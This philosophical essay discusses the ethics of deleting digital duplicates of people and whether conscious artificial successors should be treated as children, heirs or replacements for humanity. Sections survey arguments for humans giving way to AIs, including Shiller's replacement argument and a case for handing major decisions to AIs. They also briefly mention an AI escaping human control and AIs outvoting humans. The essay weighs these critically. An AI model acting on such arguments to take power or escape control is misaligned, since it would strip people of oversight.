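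Karpus and Strasser think duplicates could be genuine extensions of people in some circumstances. They start from Parfit's view that what matters in survival comes in degrees, and suggest that a person's continued existence could too. A duplicate with Ruth's turns of phrase but few of her memories, though, would extend her only slightly, if at all.

The philosopher Patrick Stokes had already compared digital remains with corpses. In *Deletion as second death* (2015), he discusses the social network profiles people leave when they die. He distinguishes the self, roughly the subject who has experiences, from the person whom others know. The self ends at death, but he thinks the person can persist through the profile. He borrows the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein's argument that we should remember the dead to rescue them from insignificance. Stokes concludes that we are obliged not to delete these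 profiles, though other considerations can outweigh this obligation. He allows exceptions for people who want to be forgotten.

An old objection, from Epicurus, is that after a death nobody is left to be harmed. Stokes suggests that Feinberg might reply that the victim is the person who, while alive, wanted her profile to last. If so, deleting Ruth's profile after she dies could harm the living Ruth who hoped people would read it. Stokes also notes that someone could accept that such harms exist but think they hardly matter at all. If that is right, a small benefit to the living could justify deletion.

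Stokes's argument gives more reason to keep Ruth's letters than to keep her duplicate. He suggests in a note that a profile abandoned long before its owner died may be more like a lock of hair than a corpse, because it lost its link with her experience while she was alive. The sentences a duplicate produces after Ruth's death never had that link. If her brother deletes the duplicate but keeps the letters and recordings, everything she actually said in them survives. But he may have trouble getting them back if she gave the only copies to a company. Of the 93 products that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 15 clearly offered customers a way to export their material.

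### When people may use a duplicate

Karpus and Strasser mention criteria that the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed in 2024 for deciding when duplicates are permissible. On these criteria, people may create and use a duplicate if:

1. the person it imitates gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use
2. it does at least some good
3. the people who deal with it know what it is
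4. somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks
5. the situation doesn't call for the real person.

Ruth's consent has to be ongoing, so she can withdraw it. If someone has died without consenting, Danaher and Nyholm suggest waiting for a period, perhaps similar to the 70 years that copyright often lasts. They propose that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a case acceptable, so cases that don't meet them all may be acceptable too. The fifth condition would normally stop Ruth from sending her duplicate to comfort her brother in hospital just because she was busy.

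This principle permits Ruth's brother to run the duplicate when all five conditions are met, but doesn't require him to. He can stop if he finds the conversations dull. A duty to keep it would need another reason, such as a promise to Ruth that he would let it finish her book.

*Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible, two-tier framework. The framework is based on considerations of harm and proportionality, supported by four values: permission to use the information, transparency, authenticity and appropriate access. How much each value counts depends on the setting. The paper recommends treating duplicates as tools for particular contexts, so a use that is acceptable in a museum might be unacceptable in a hospital.

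By this reasoning, a harmful use may be a reason to stop that use without deleting the duplicate. A person may also have several duplicates. In *I Contain Multitudes*, D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski expect people to leave different ones for their families, the public, historians and unfinished projects. Ruth's family could delete a chatty version that upset them and let a library keep another for researchers.

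Deleting a duplicate can also harm the living. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) examines how a relationship with a duplicate could affect a user's values, concerns and interests. If Ruth's brother had talked to her duplicate every evening for five years, deleting it without warning could hurt him badly. That would be a reason to warn him and perhaps to let him stop gradually, even if nobody owed Ruth anything.

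### Who may delete it

These approaches disagree more about what Ruth's heirs or a company may do with her duplicate than about her own right to delete it. The table shows what each approach seems to imply.

| Starting point | Ruth, while alive | Her heirs | The company that runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It serves her plans and relationships | May delete it, giving up those benefits | Have a reason to wait until it has done what she wanted | Would frustrate her plans by deleting it early |
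| It is a proxy | May delete it like any possession | May delete it if they inherit it | Needs the owner's agreement |
| It is an extension of her | May delete it or leave instructions | Should follow her wishes and may need to mark the occasion | Should follow her wishes and give the family time |
| It has the standing of digital remains | May choose to be forgotten | Need a good reason, unless she wanted to be forgotten | Needs a better reason than a small saving |
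| Using it requires her consent | May withdraw consent at any time | May delete it, and should not run it against her wishes | The same as her heirs |
| Harm and proportionality decide | Should consider anyone who depends on it | Should compare the harm of keeping and deleting it | Should do the same and give warning |

Dennett and the researchers agreed that no third party would have access to his digital duplicate and that it would not survive him. He died in 2024, and Karpus and Strasser report that it was "deleted as agreed". Even someone who regarded the duplicate as an extension of Dennett should accept the deletion, since he had chosen it. Keeping the duplicate would have broken a promise to him, and he was no longer alive to release the researchers from it.

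After learning that he had terminal cancer, Michael Bommer worked with a company called Eternos on a duplicate that could answer questions in his voice, and recorded 300 phrases for it. Shi and DiFranzo cite a German report that the duplicate would belong to his wife, who could decide whether to delete it. She was unsure whether she would use it at all. Bommer's enthusiasm didn't oblige her to talk to it, and if he left the choice to her, she wouldn't wrong him by deleting it.

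Heirs may disagree about whether to keep a duplicate. Suppose Ruth's niece can't bear to hear the duplicate's voice, while Ruth's brother finds it comforting. Shi and DiFranzo think people affected by a duplicate should be able to ask for a review, a correction or the removal of part of it, without each having an equal veto. The brother could keep a version that only writes, or agree never to play the voice when his niece visits.

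The family's claim is stronger when a stranger makes the duplicate. In March 2024, people posted synthetic videos of the dead Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang greeting his fans. His father said nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the content to be removed. It was reportedly taken down later, but Shi and DiFranzo could not verify that it had gone from the whole platform. The makers could hardly appeal to a duty to preserve Qiao's legacy, since neither he nor his family had asked for the videos.

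Companies have the most control over duplicates, and Zohny thinks this is a reason not to leave one behind. Advertisers have already made Fred Astaire dance with a vacuum cleaner after his death. A company could make an ordinary person's duplicate recommend products to her family, or argue for causes she opposed, long after everyone who knew her had died. Zohny also worries that talking to a duplicate could slowly change relatives' memories of the person. Karpus and Strasser describe an art project that gives this some support. The Berlin collective Laokoon reconstructed a woman's life from five years of her Google searches, and an actress played her in a film. When the woman met the actress, she ended the meeting because her memories were getting mixed up with the fiction.

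Deleting a duplicate may not remove the danger completely. Zohny points out that someone could question it at length beforehand and train a new one on its answers. If Ruth wants hers deleted after her death, she should therefore limit who can use it while she is alive, as Dennett did.

Many companies don't clearly explain how customers can leave. Shi and DiFranzo found that 53 of the 93 products offered deletion on request and 16 let people delete their accounts. Another 15 had unclear arrangements, and nine showed no way to delete anything. Eighteen gave outsiders no visible way to object. Some of these companies may have procedures they don't publish, but a grieving relative would have to write and ask.

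The European Union's data-protection law gives living people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data deleted, but it leaves rules about dead people's data to member states. Shi and DiFranzo list two Californian laws from 2024. One covers the use of dead people's digital replicas in certain expressive works, and the other restricts some contracts for replicas. These laws limit what companies may do with a duplicate, but they don't require anyone to keep one running.

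Suppose the company that runs Ruth's duplicate goes bankrupt and an advertising firm offers to buy the file. Ruth agreed to let her brother talk to the duplicate, but she didn't agree to let anyone use it to sell products. The company should notify her brother, return her letters and recordings to him, and let him move the duplicate elsewhere if she would have allowed it. If he doesn't want it, the company should delete it rather than sell it.

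## Successors regarded as children or heirs

Some writers expect conscious artificial beings to take over humanity's work and resources one day, and think we should regard them as our children. Ruth could leave her house to such a being, just as she could to her brother, but not to a digital duplicate, because the duplicate isn't conscious and there would be nobody to receive it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularised this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to become independent eventually, as grown children do, while humanity faded away like an ageing parent. Most of these successors would not be copies of anyone. Suppose the laboratory builds a conscious AI called Nell. Engineers train her on an enormous library of human writing, including two chapters of Ruth's book, and she turns out to be a pacifist who loves old songs. She has none of Ruth's memories,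 and Ruth had no part in the decision to make her. If Ruth owes Nell the care due to a child or an heir, it must be because Nell descends from human culture or because of the values Nell holds.

### Hanson on our descendants

Robin Hanson, who imagined the economy of emulated workers, defends this view in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 article for Quillette. He argues against people who want to stop AI research until they can guarantee that AIs will always do as we wish. He thinks evolution gave us a fear of powerful strangers, and that we are wrong to feel it towards future AIs because they will be our descendants.

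Hanson uses the word "genes" for whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants. These were mostly in DNA for billions of years, but he thinks most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. We are now giving AIs our tendencies to value things like friendship, music, law and liberty, which they will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. He wants us to leave AIs free to adapt to new worlds and choose what they become.

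Hanson compares his opponents to someone who would forbid people to leave Earth in case settlers in space one day outnumber the people on Earth and kill them. He says it might make sense to take sides once both groups exist, but before then evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant.

We can turn this into an argument for treating artificial successors as children or heirs:

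1. Artificial successors derive from us.
2. They carry on much of what we value.
3. Children and heirs are fit objects of care because they derive from us and carry on what we value.
4. So artificial successors deserve similar care.

Premise 1 is true in Hanson's broad sense of "descendant", since Nell would not think as she does without human writing. But that sense is too broad, because it also makes descendants of the two hundred pupils who learned their style from a piano teacher, and she doesn't owe any of them a home. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread), says Hanson fails to make a basic distinction. An obvious one is between having a child and teaching somebody. Both pass something on, but only having a child normally brings a parent's duties.

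Hanson also says that natural selection favours instincts to favour our descendants. This may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't establish what anyone owes. A man who donated sperm to every clinic in the country would do very well by the standard of natural selection, and nobody has a duty to imitate him. A couple who adopt instead of having their own children do badly by that standard, but they owe their adopted child as much as other parents owe theirs.

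Premise 1 is also vague about who "us" refers to. Hanson writes about humanity as a whole, but a parent's duties belong to particular people. Your neighbour's son is a descendant of humanity too, but your neighbour is responsible for providing for him. Similarly, the company that built Nell has a maker's duties to her, but Ruth contributed only two chapters out of millions of texts.

### Whether successors would share our values

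In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes a discussion in which Hanson says we should expect premise 2 to be true for a commercial reason, because making AIs act as if they have our values is the best way to make them successful products. Hanson adds that we get young humans to share our values in the same way. Someone called Katja objects that AIs could have any values at all, while humans can't, perhaps because we are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answers that anthropology shows that human values can be extremely varied.

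Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, thinks Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs will have values like ours because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. A waiter may act as if he enjoys your company when he only wants a tip. Parents teach children to say sorry before they feel sorry, but they can usually expect the feeling to follow because they know other people who came to feel it. We have no such experience with beings like Nell.

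Hanson's second defence is that our biological descendants won't share our values either. In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon, he wrote that as change speeds up, people live to see larger changes in values, which gives older generations more reason to dislike the values of younger and more powerful ones. A reader replied that although people often have different values from their ancestors, they don't typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate them.

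Carlsmith questions the common argument that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. But Hanson thinks reason had little to do with most changes in values, and that the Greeks might be horrified by ours however long they reflected. If so, we should expect our descendants' values to horrify us in the same way, and Carlsmith asks why we should welcome that.

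This defence also makes premise 2 irrelevant. If our great-grandchildren won't share our values and we should favour them anyway, shared values can't be the reason. Hanson says that selection favours caring about descendants, "even those who differ greatly from you". His argument then depends on descent alone, and descent in his broad sense also connects the piano teacher to her pupils.

### Children and heirs

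Premise 3 treats children and heirs alike. Many people leave their property to their children, but children and heirs have different claims. Parents owe a child care because they brought it into existence or agreed to look after it, and because it can't manage alone. They owe it this care even though a baby has done nothing to earn it and may grow up to despise their values.

An heir receives what other people leave behind, and may be rich, middle-aged and able to manage without help. Ruth could leave her savings to her niece or to the peace library. If she chose the library, she would probably do so because it carries on something she values. But the library has no claim to her savings before she chooses it, and she can change her will until she dies.

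So premise 3 combines reasons that support different conclusions. Parents owe a child care partly because they made it, while a person might choose a particular heir partly because the heir will carry on what she values. The company has to keep supplying Nell with electricity whether or not she remains a pacifist. Ruth might want to give Nell her notes on conscientious objectors because Nell would use them well, but that doesn't oblige her to.

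### Caring, creating and giving way

Talk of mind children can lead to three conclusions:

- we should care for artificial successors that already exist
- we should create them
- we should give way to them.

The duties to care for a successor, to create one and to make way for one each need a separate argument. A couple with one daughter must look after her, but they don't have to have another child or move out when she turns eighteen so that she can have the house.

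Hanson's analogy with space is about creation, since he asks how we should regard descendants who don't exist yet. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants to fill the universe with paperclips. If you divert it to another button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. The example shows that declining to create a particular successor needn't wrong it. But Carlsmith adds that current methods of training AIs are less like choosing between buttons and raise more serious worries about brainwashing.

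In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues for creating successors. His "offspring" are more like heirs than children, since they need not depend on a parent, bond with one or grow up. They should think much as we do and have similar values, but be less subject to illness and other biological weaknesses.

Danaher starts from Scheffler's claim that our lives would lose much of their meaning if we knew that humanity would end soon after our deaths. In Scheffler's first example, an asteroid would kill our children and friends, so our dismay might only be about them. He therefore also imagines that everyone on Earth becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, and the only people lost are strangers who would have been born later. Scheffler thinks most of us would still despair. Danaher concludes that the existence of future people can matter to us even if we aren't their parents,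 and that it would be enough if they lived roughly as we do. Artificial beings could live that way. They could also travel between stars without air or water, and creating them would spare women the burdens of pregnancy.

To test this, Danaher imagines that the next generation consists entirely of artificial beings with hopes like ours, and that a disaster will destroy them all thirty days after you die. He thinks this would dismay us about as much as Scheffler's asteroid. Perhaps it would, but many people would also be dismayed to learn that all whales were going to die, and they wouldn't accept whales as a substitute for future humans. We would learn more by asking whether people in the infertile world would stop despairing if engineers promised them robots. Some might, especially those who already had robot friends.

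Danaher says his argument is about how successors would affect us. It gives us a reason to create them similar to a novelist's reason for wanting readers after her death, and the novelist doesn't owe it to those readers to create them. He also doesn't think we should stop having biological children, as both kinds of offspring could exist together.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller thinks we should eventually give way altogether. Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues roughly as follows:

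1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, but without our worst faults.
2. These beings could have much better lives than humans and use fewer resources.
3. If we can make future lives much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. We could replace humanity without giving up much ourselves.
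5. So we should replace humanity with artificial beings.

Shiller supports premise 3 with a principle that more people accept, that we shouldn't make the future much worse for a small gain. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own profit, even though many of the people who suffered would never have been born if we had acted differently. He sees no good reason to accept this principle but deny that we should make the future much better for a small loss.

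He claims only that replacing ourselves with artificial beings would be the good and decent thing to do. He leaves open whether it would be a duty, and allows that people may have a right to have natural children. He does not propose forcing or killing anyone. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have artificial beings for company.

One objection is that our faults give human life its depth. Shiller replies that engineers could build in whatever faults improve a life, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Some people would rather improve humans, but Shiller says that starting again is probably easier than repairing an old design, and that improved humans would still need food and land. Others value humanity for the variety it adds to the world. Shiller thinks artificial beings could be more varied than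 we are, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

Premise 4 is harder to defend. Shiller considers the loneliness of the last humans, but he says little about people who want grandchildren or want human music to continue. If Scheffler is right about the infertile world, people living through humanity's decline could lose a great deal. Shiller could reply that artificial successors would comfort them, but then he needs something like Danaher's claim that such successors can replace human ones in our hopes. He could also call the attachment to humanity a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But a preference for one race usually harms people of other races who already exist, while Nell's possible successors lose nothing if nobody creates them.

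*A case against successionism for Galaxy-brain Gavin* tries to find an impartial reason for preferring humanity. It starts from the premise that evolution formed us through countless generations, each slightly better than the last. Shiller would answer that evolution selected our ancestors for survival, which didn't necessarily make their lives better. His answer would have to hold for a great many human traits, but he can point to cancer and old age.

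Shiller's argument doesn't depend on the successors being our children or sharing our values. If contented beings from another planet could use the Earth more efficiently than we do, the same reasoning would favour leaving it to them. His successors would not be entitled to replace us, either. We might fail to do something good by keeping the Earth, but it is hard to name anyone we would have wronged.

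### Successors as an insurance policy

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose creating artificial successors as a fallback in case runaway climate change or a pandemic wipes out humanity. They would not have humans give way to these successors voluntarily. Engineers would give AI systems human knowledge and some of our better dispositions, without uploading anyone's mind, so that something of human value would survive in a world where no human could live.

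Erler replied in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024) that the plan to create AI successors may accept human extinction too quickly. The money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing it. The plan would also work badly if the cause of extinction were an AI that escaped human control, because that AI might take the successors' computers for its own use. If the successors were powerful enough to stop it, Erler says, we would expect them to be able to save humanity as well.

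In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça deny that they are quick to accept extinction. They think we can try to prevent it and prepare for failure at the same time. People do both for house fires when they install smoke alarms and buy insurance. The comparison supports their view if creating successors takes few resources, but a householder who could afford only one might do better to buy the alarm.

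Writers disagree more deeply about consciousness. Lavazza and Vilaça allow that the successors might not be conscious. Erler asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, unaware of anything, even if we wrote a great novel that nobody would consciously read. He doubts that a world full of unconscious experts would have much value. Danaher is less worried, saying that we judge whether other people are conscious from their behaviour and could judge artificial beings the same way. But other people also have brains like ours, and a talking machine doesn't provide that additional evidence of consciousness.

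Lavazza and Vilaça answer that unconscious successors could still preserve what we leave behind and work towards new forms of conscious life. Such machines would be more like executors than heirs, because they would hold our legacy for others who could enjoy it, not for their own sake. If the machines had no experiences, we would owe them nothing, although we might have good reason to build them.

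### Handing over decisions

People could also hand over power to successors without dying out. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should eventually make most of the important decisions, because they could become wiser, better informed and faster than we are. They should first show that they have no hidden plans of their own, make good decisions in less important matters, and are willing to change their values when they hear good arguments. Humans might keep control of nearby parts of space.

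The essay compares this with the way each generation takes over from the one before, without anyone deciding to hand over power. It suggests that giving political rights to conscious AIs could have the same effect, since they might outnumber us. The comparison is imperfect. Young people gain a vote without their parents losing one, even if the children have better judgment, and most of the older generation's power passes to them because older people retire or die. But if there were a thousand AIs for every human, AIs could outvote us on almost everything even if we all kept our votes.

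This argument also gives little weight to premise 2. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that may come to disagree with us, and would trust them because of their wisdom. For the same reason, a patient may let a good surgeon decide how to operate, without regarding her as his child.

### Preferring one's own family

Panickssery feels a loyalty to humanity as a whole that extends from her loyalty to her relatives, and she doesn't want artificial beings to replace humanity, even if they are wiser and happier. She says that biology gave her this preference. She agrees that a theory on which only biological humans have value would be hard to defend, but she objects when people who would welcome our replacement tell her to ignore her preference. She could understand someone who thought human extinction was certain and was glad that AIs would remain, but not someone who would choose extinction.

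She does accept very gradual change, as long as each generation comes from the one before, endorses the change and isn't simply replaced. She compares this to human evolution from apes, and contrasts it with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She might even accept descendants who had evolved from her family in a very fast computer simulation, but only if everyone along the way lived a full life, because she values her children whether or not they produce grandchildren.

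Panickssery objects to somebody else taking her family's place, not to silicon as such or to descendants who are very unlike her. Her endorsement condition is hard to apply, though. No ape endorsed becoming human, and one reader of her essay said that growing up had changed him in ways he had dreaded fifteen years earlier and now fully approved of. His development would fail the test if approval has to come beforehand, but if later approval is enough, the llamas might pass it.

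Another reader objected that people can love successors who are not their kin. This reader would want to meet a successor first, and to feel the kind of joy people get from watching a child play and learn. Adoptive parents show that love doesn't require shared genes, so Panickssery might well come to love Nell. But she could love Nell without wanting Nell to replace her nephew, just as a man who loves his stepdaughter doesn't normally want his sister's children to disappear. She also wouldn't wrong Nell by failing to love her.

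The same reader pointed out that we needn't endorse every inborn preference, such as an urge to hurt opponents. A third person replied that we should keep preferences that don't conflict with our other aims. The reader answered that a preference for humans could conflict with those aims if a world full of humans left no room for conscious AIs.

This exchange shows that Panickssery can't defend her preference just by saying it is natural. But she can say she has thought about it and still approves of it, as most parents do when they favour their own children. That doesn't justify every way of acting on it. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education rather than a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it. Likewise, Panickssery may oppose building beings like Nell, but once Nell exists, nobody may switch her off to heat a nephew's swimming pool.

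Another reader suggested that anyone who is happy for grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist and disagrees only about the terms. But grandchildren usually outlive us rather than displace us. A man can be pleased that his daughter will have his house one day and still refuse to leave it tomorrow.

### What shared values add

Whether an AI is aligned, meaning that its goals match ours, may not determine whether it is part of the family or a stranger. The table compares Nell with visitors from another planet.

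| | People made it | It shares our values | Who owes it a child's care | Would it make a good heir? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell, while she is a pacifist who loves old songs | Yes | Yes | The company that made her | Yes |
| Nell, if she comes to reject most of what we value | Yes | No | The company that made her | Probably not |
| Visitors who value what we do | No | Yes | Nobody on Earth | Yes |
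| Visitors who value nothing that we do | No | No | Nobody on Earth | No |

Who owes care depends on who made the being, and shared values affect only whether it would make a good heir. The company would still owe Nell care if she turned against everything it stood for, just as pacifist parents must still feed a ten-year-old son who admires generals. People are most likely to dispute the second row, because they may feel that the company could disown her in that case.

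A disobedient child is a weaker example than it seems, because a child can disobey his parents and still share their values. A boy whose father taught him to be honest may refuse to help his father cheat a customer. Nell might refuse to design missiles for the company because she agrees with Ruth about war. Her refusal would show that obedience isn't necessary, but not whether shared values are. The boy who admires generals is a better test because he disagrees with his parents on something they care deeply about.

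Values matter much more when we decide whether to hand over power. Carlsmith says we can reasonably fear and try to stop someone who has no objection to murder without being prejudiced against him for being different. Parents may still love a grown son who has threatened to burn the house down, but they shouldn't give him the keys. They can safely give the keys to a daughter who votes for another party and hates their music, as long as they know she won't hurt anyone. So alignment in the sense of complete agreement seems too strict a test even for handing over power.

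The visitors who share our values raise the opposite problem. If humanity were dying out anyway, we might be glad to leave them the Earth, and they might look after our libraries as well as Nell would. But we wouldn't have to pay for their children's schooling, which we would if shared values made them our family. If their ship broke down, we should help them as we would any strangers in danger.

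A defender of the argument could reply that coming from someone and sharing their values create a claim only in combination. The visitors share our values but don't come from us. Nell has both connections to Ruth, since she learned partly from Ruth's chapters and agrees with them. But the piano teacher's best pupil also got her style from the teacher and carries on what the teacher loves, and the teacher still doesn't owe her a home. Parents do owe a home to an adopted son, though he may have neither their genes nor their opinions.

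Ruth might still choose Nell as an heir. If Ruth's brother has no interest in conscientious objectors, she could leave Nell her notes and enough money to finish the book. If the law let Nell inherit, she would be entitled to both after Ruth's death, and the brother would wrong her by keeping them. But Nell's entitlement would come from the will, and she would have it even if she had stopped being a pacifist the week before Ruth died.
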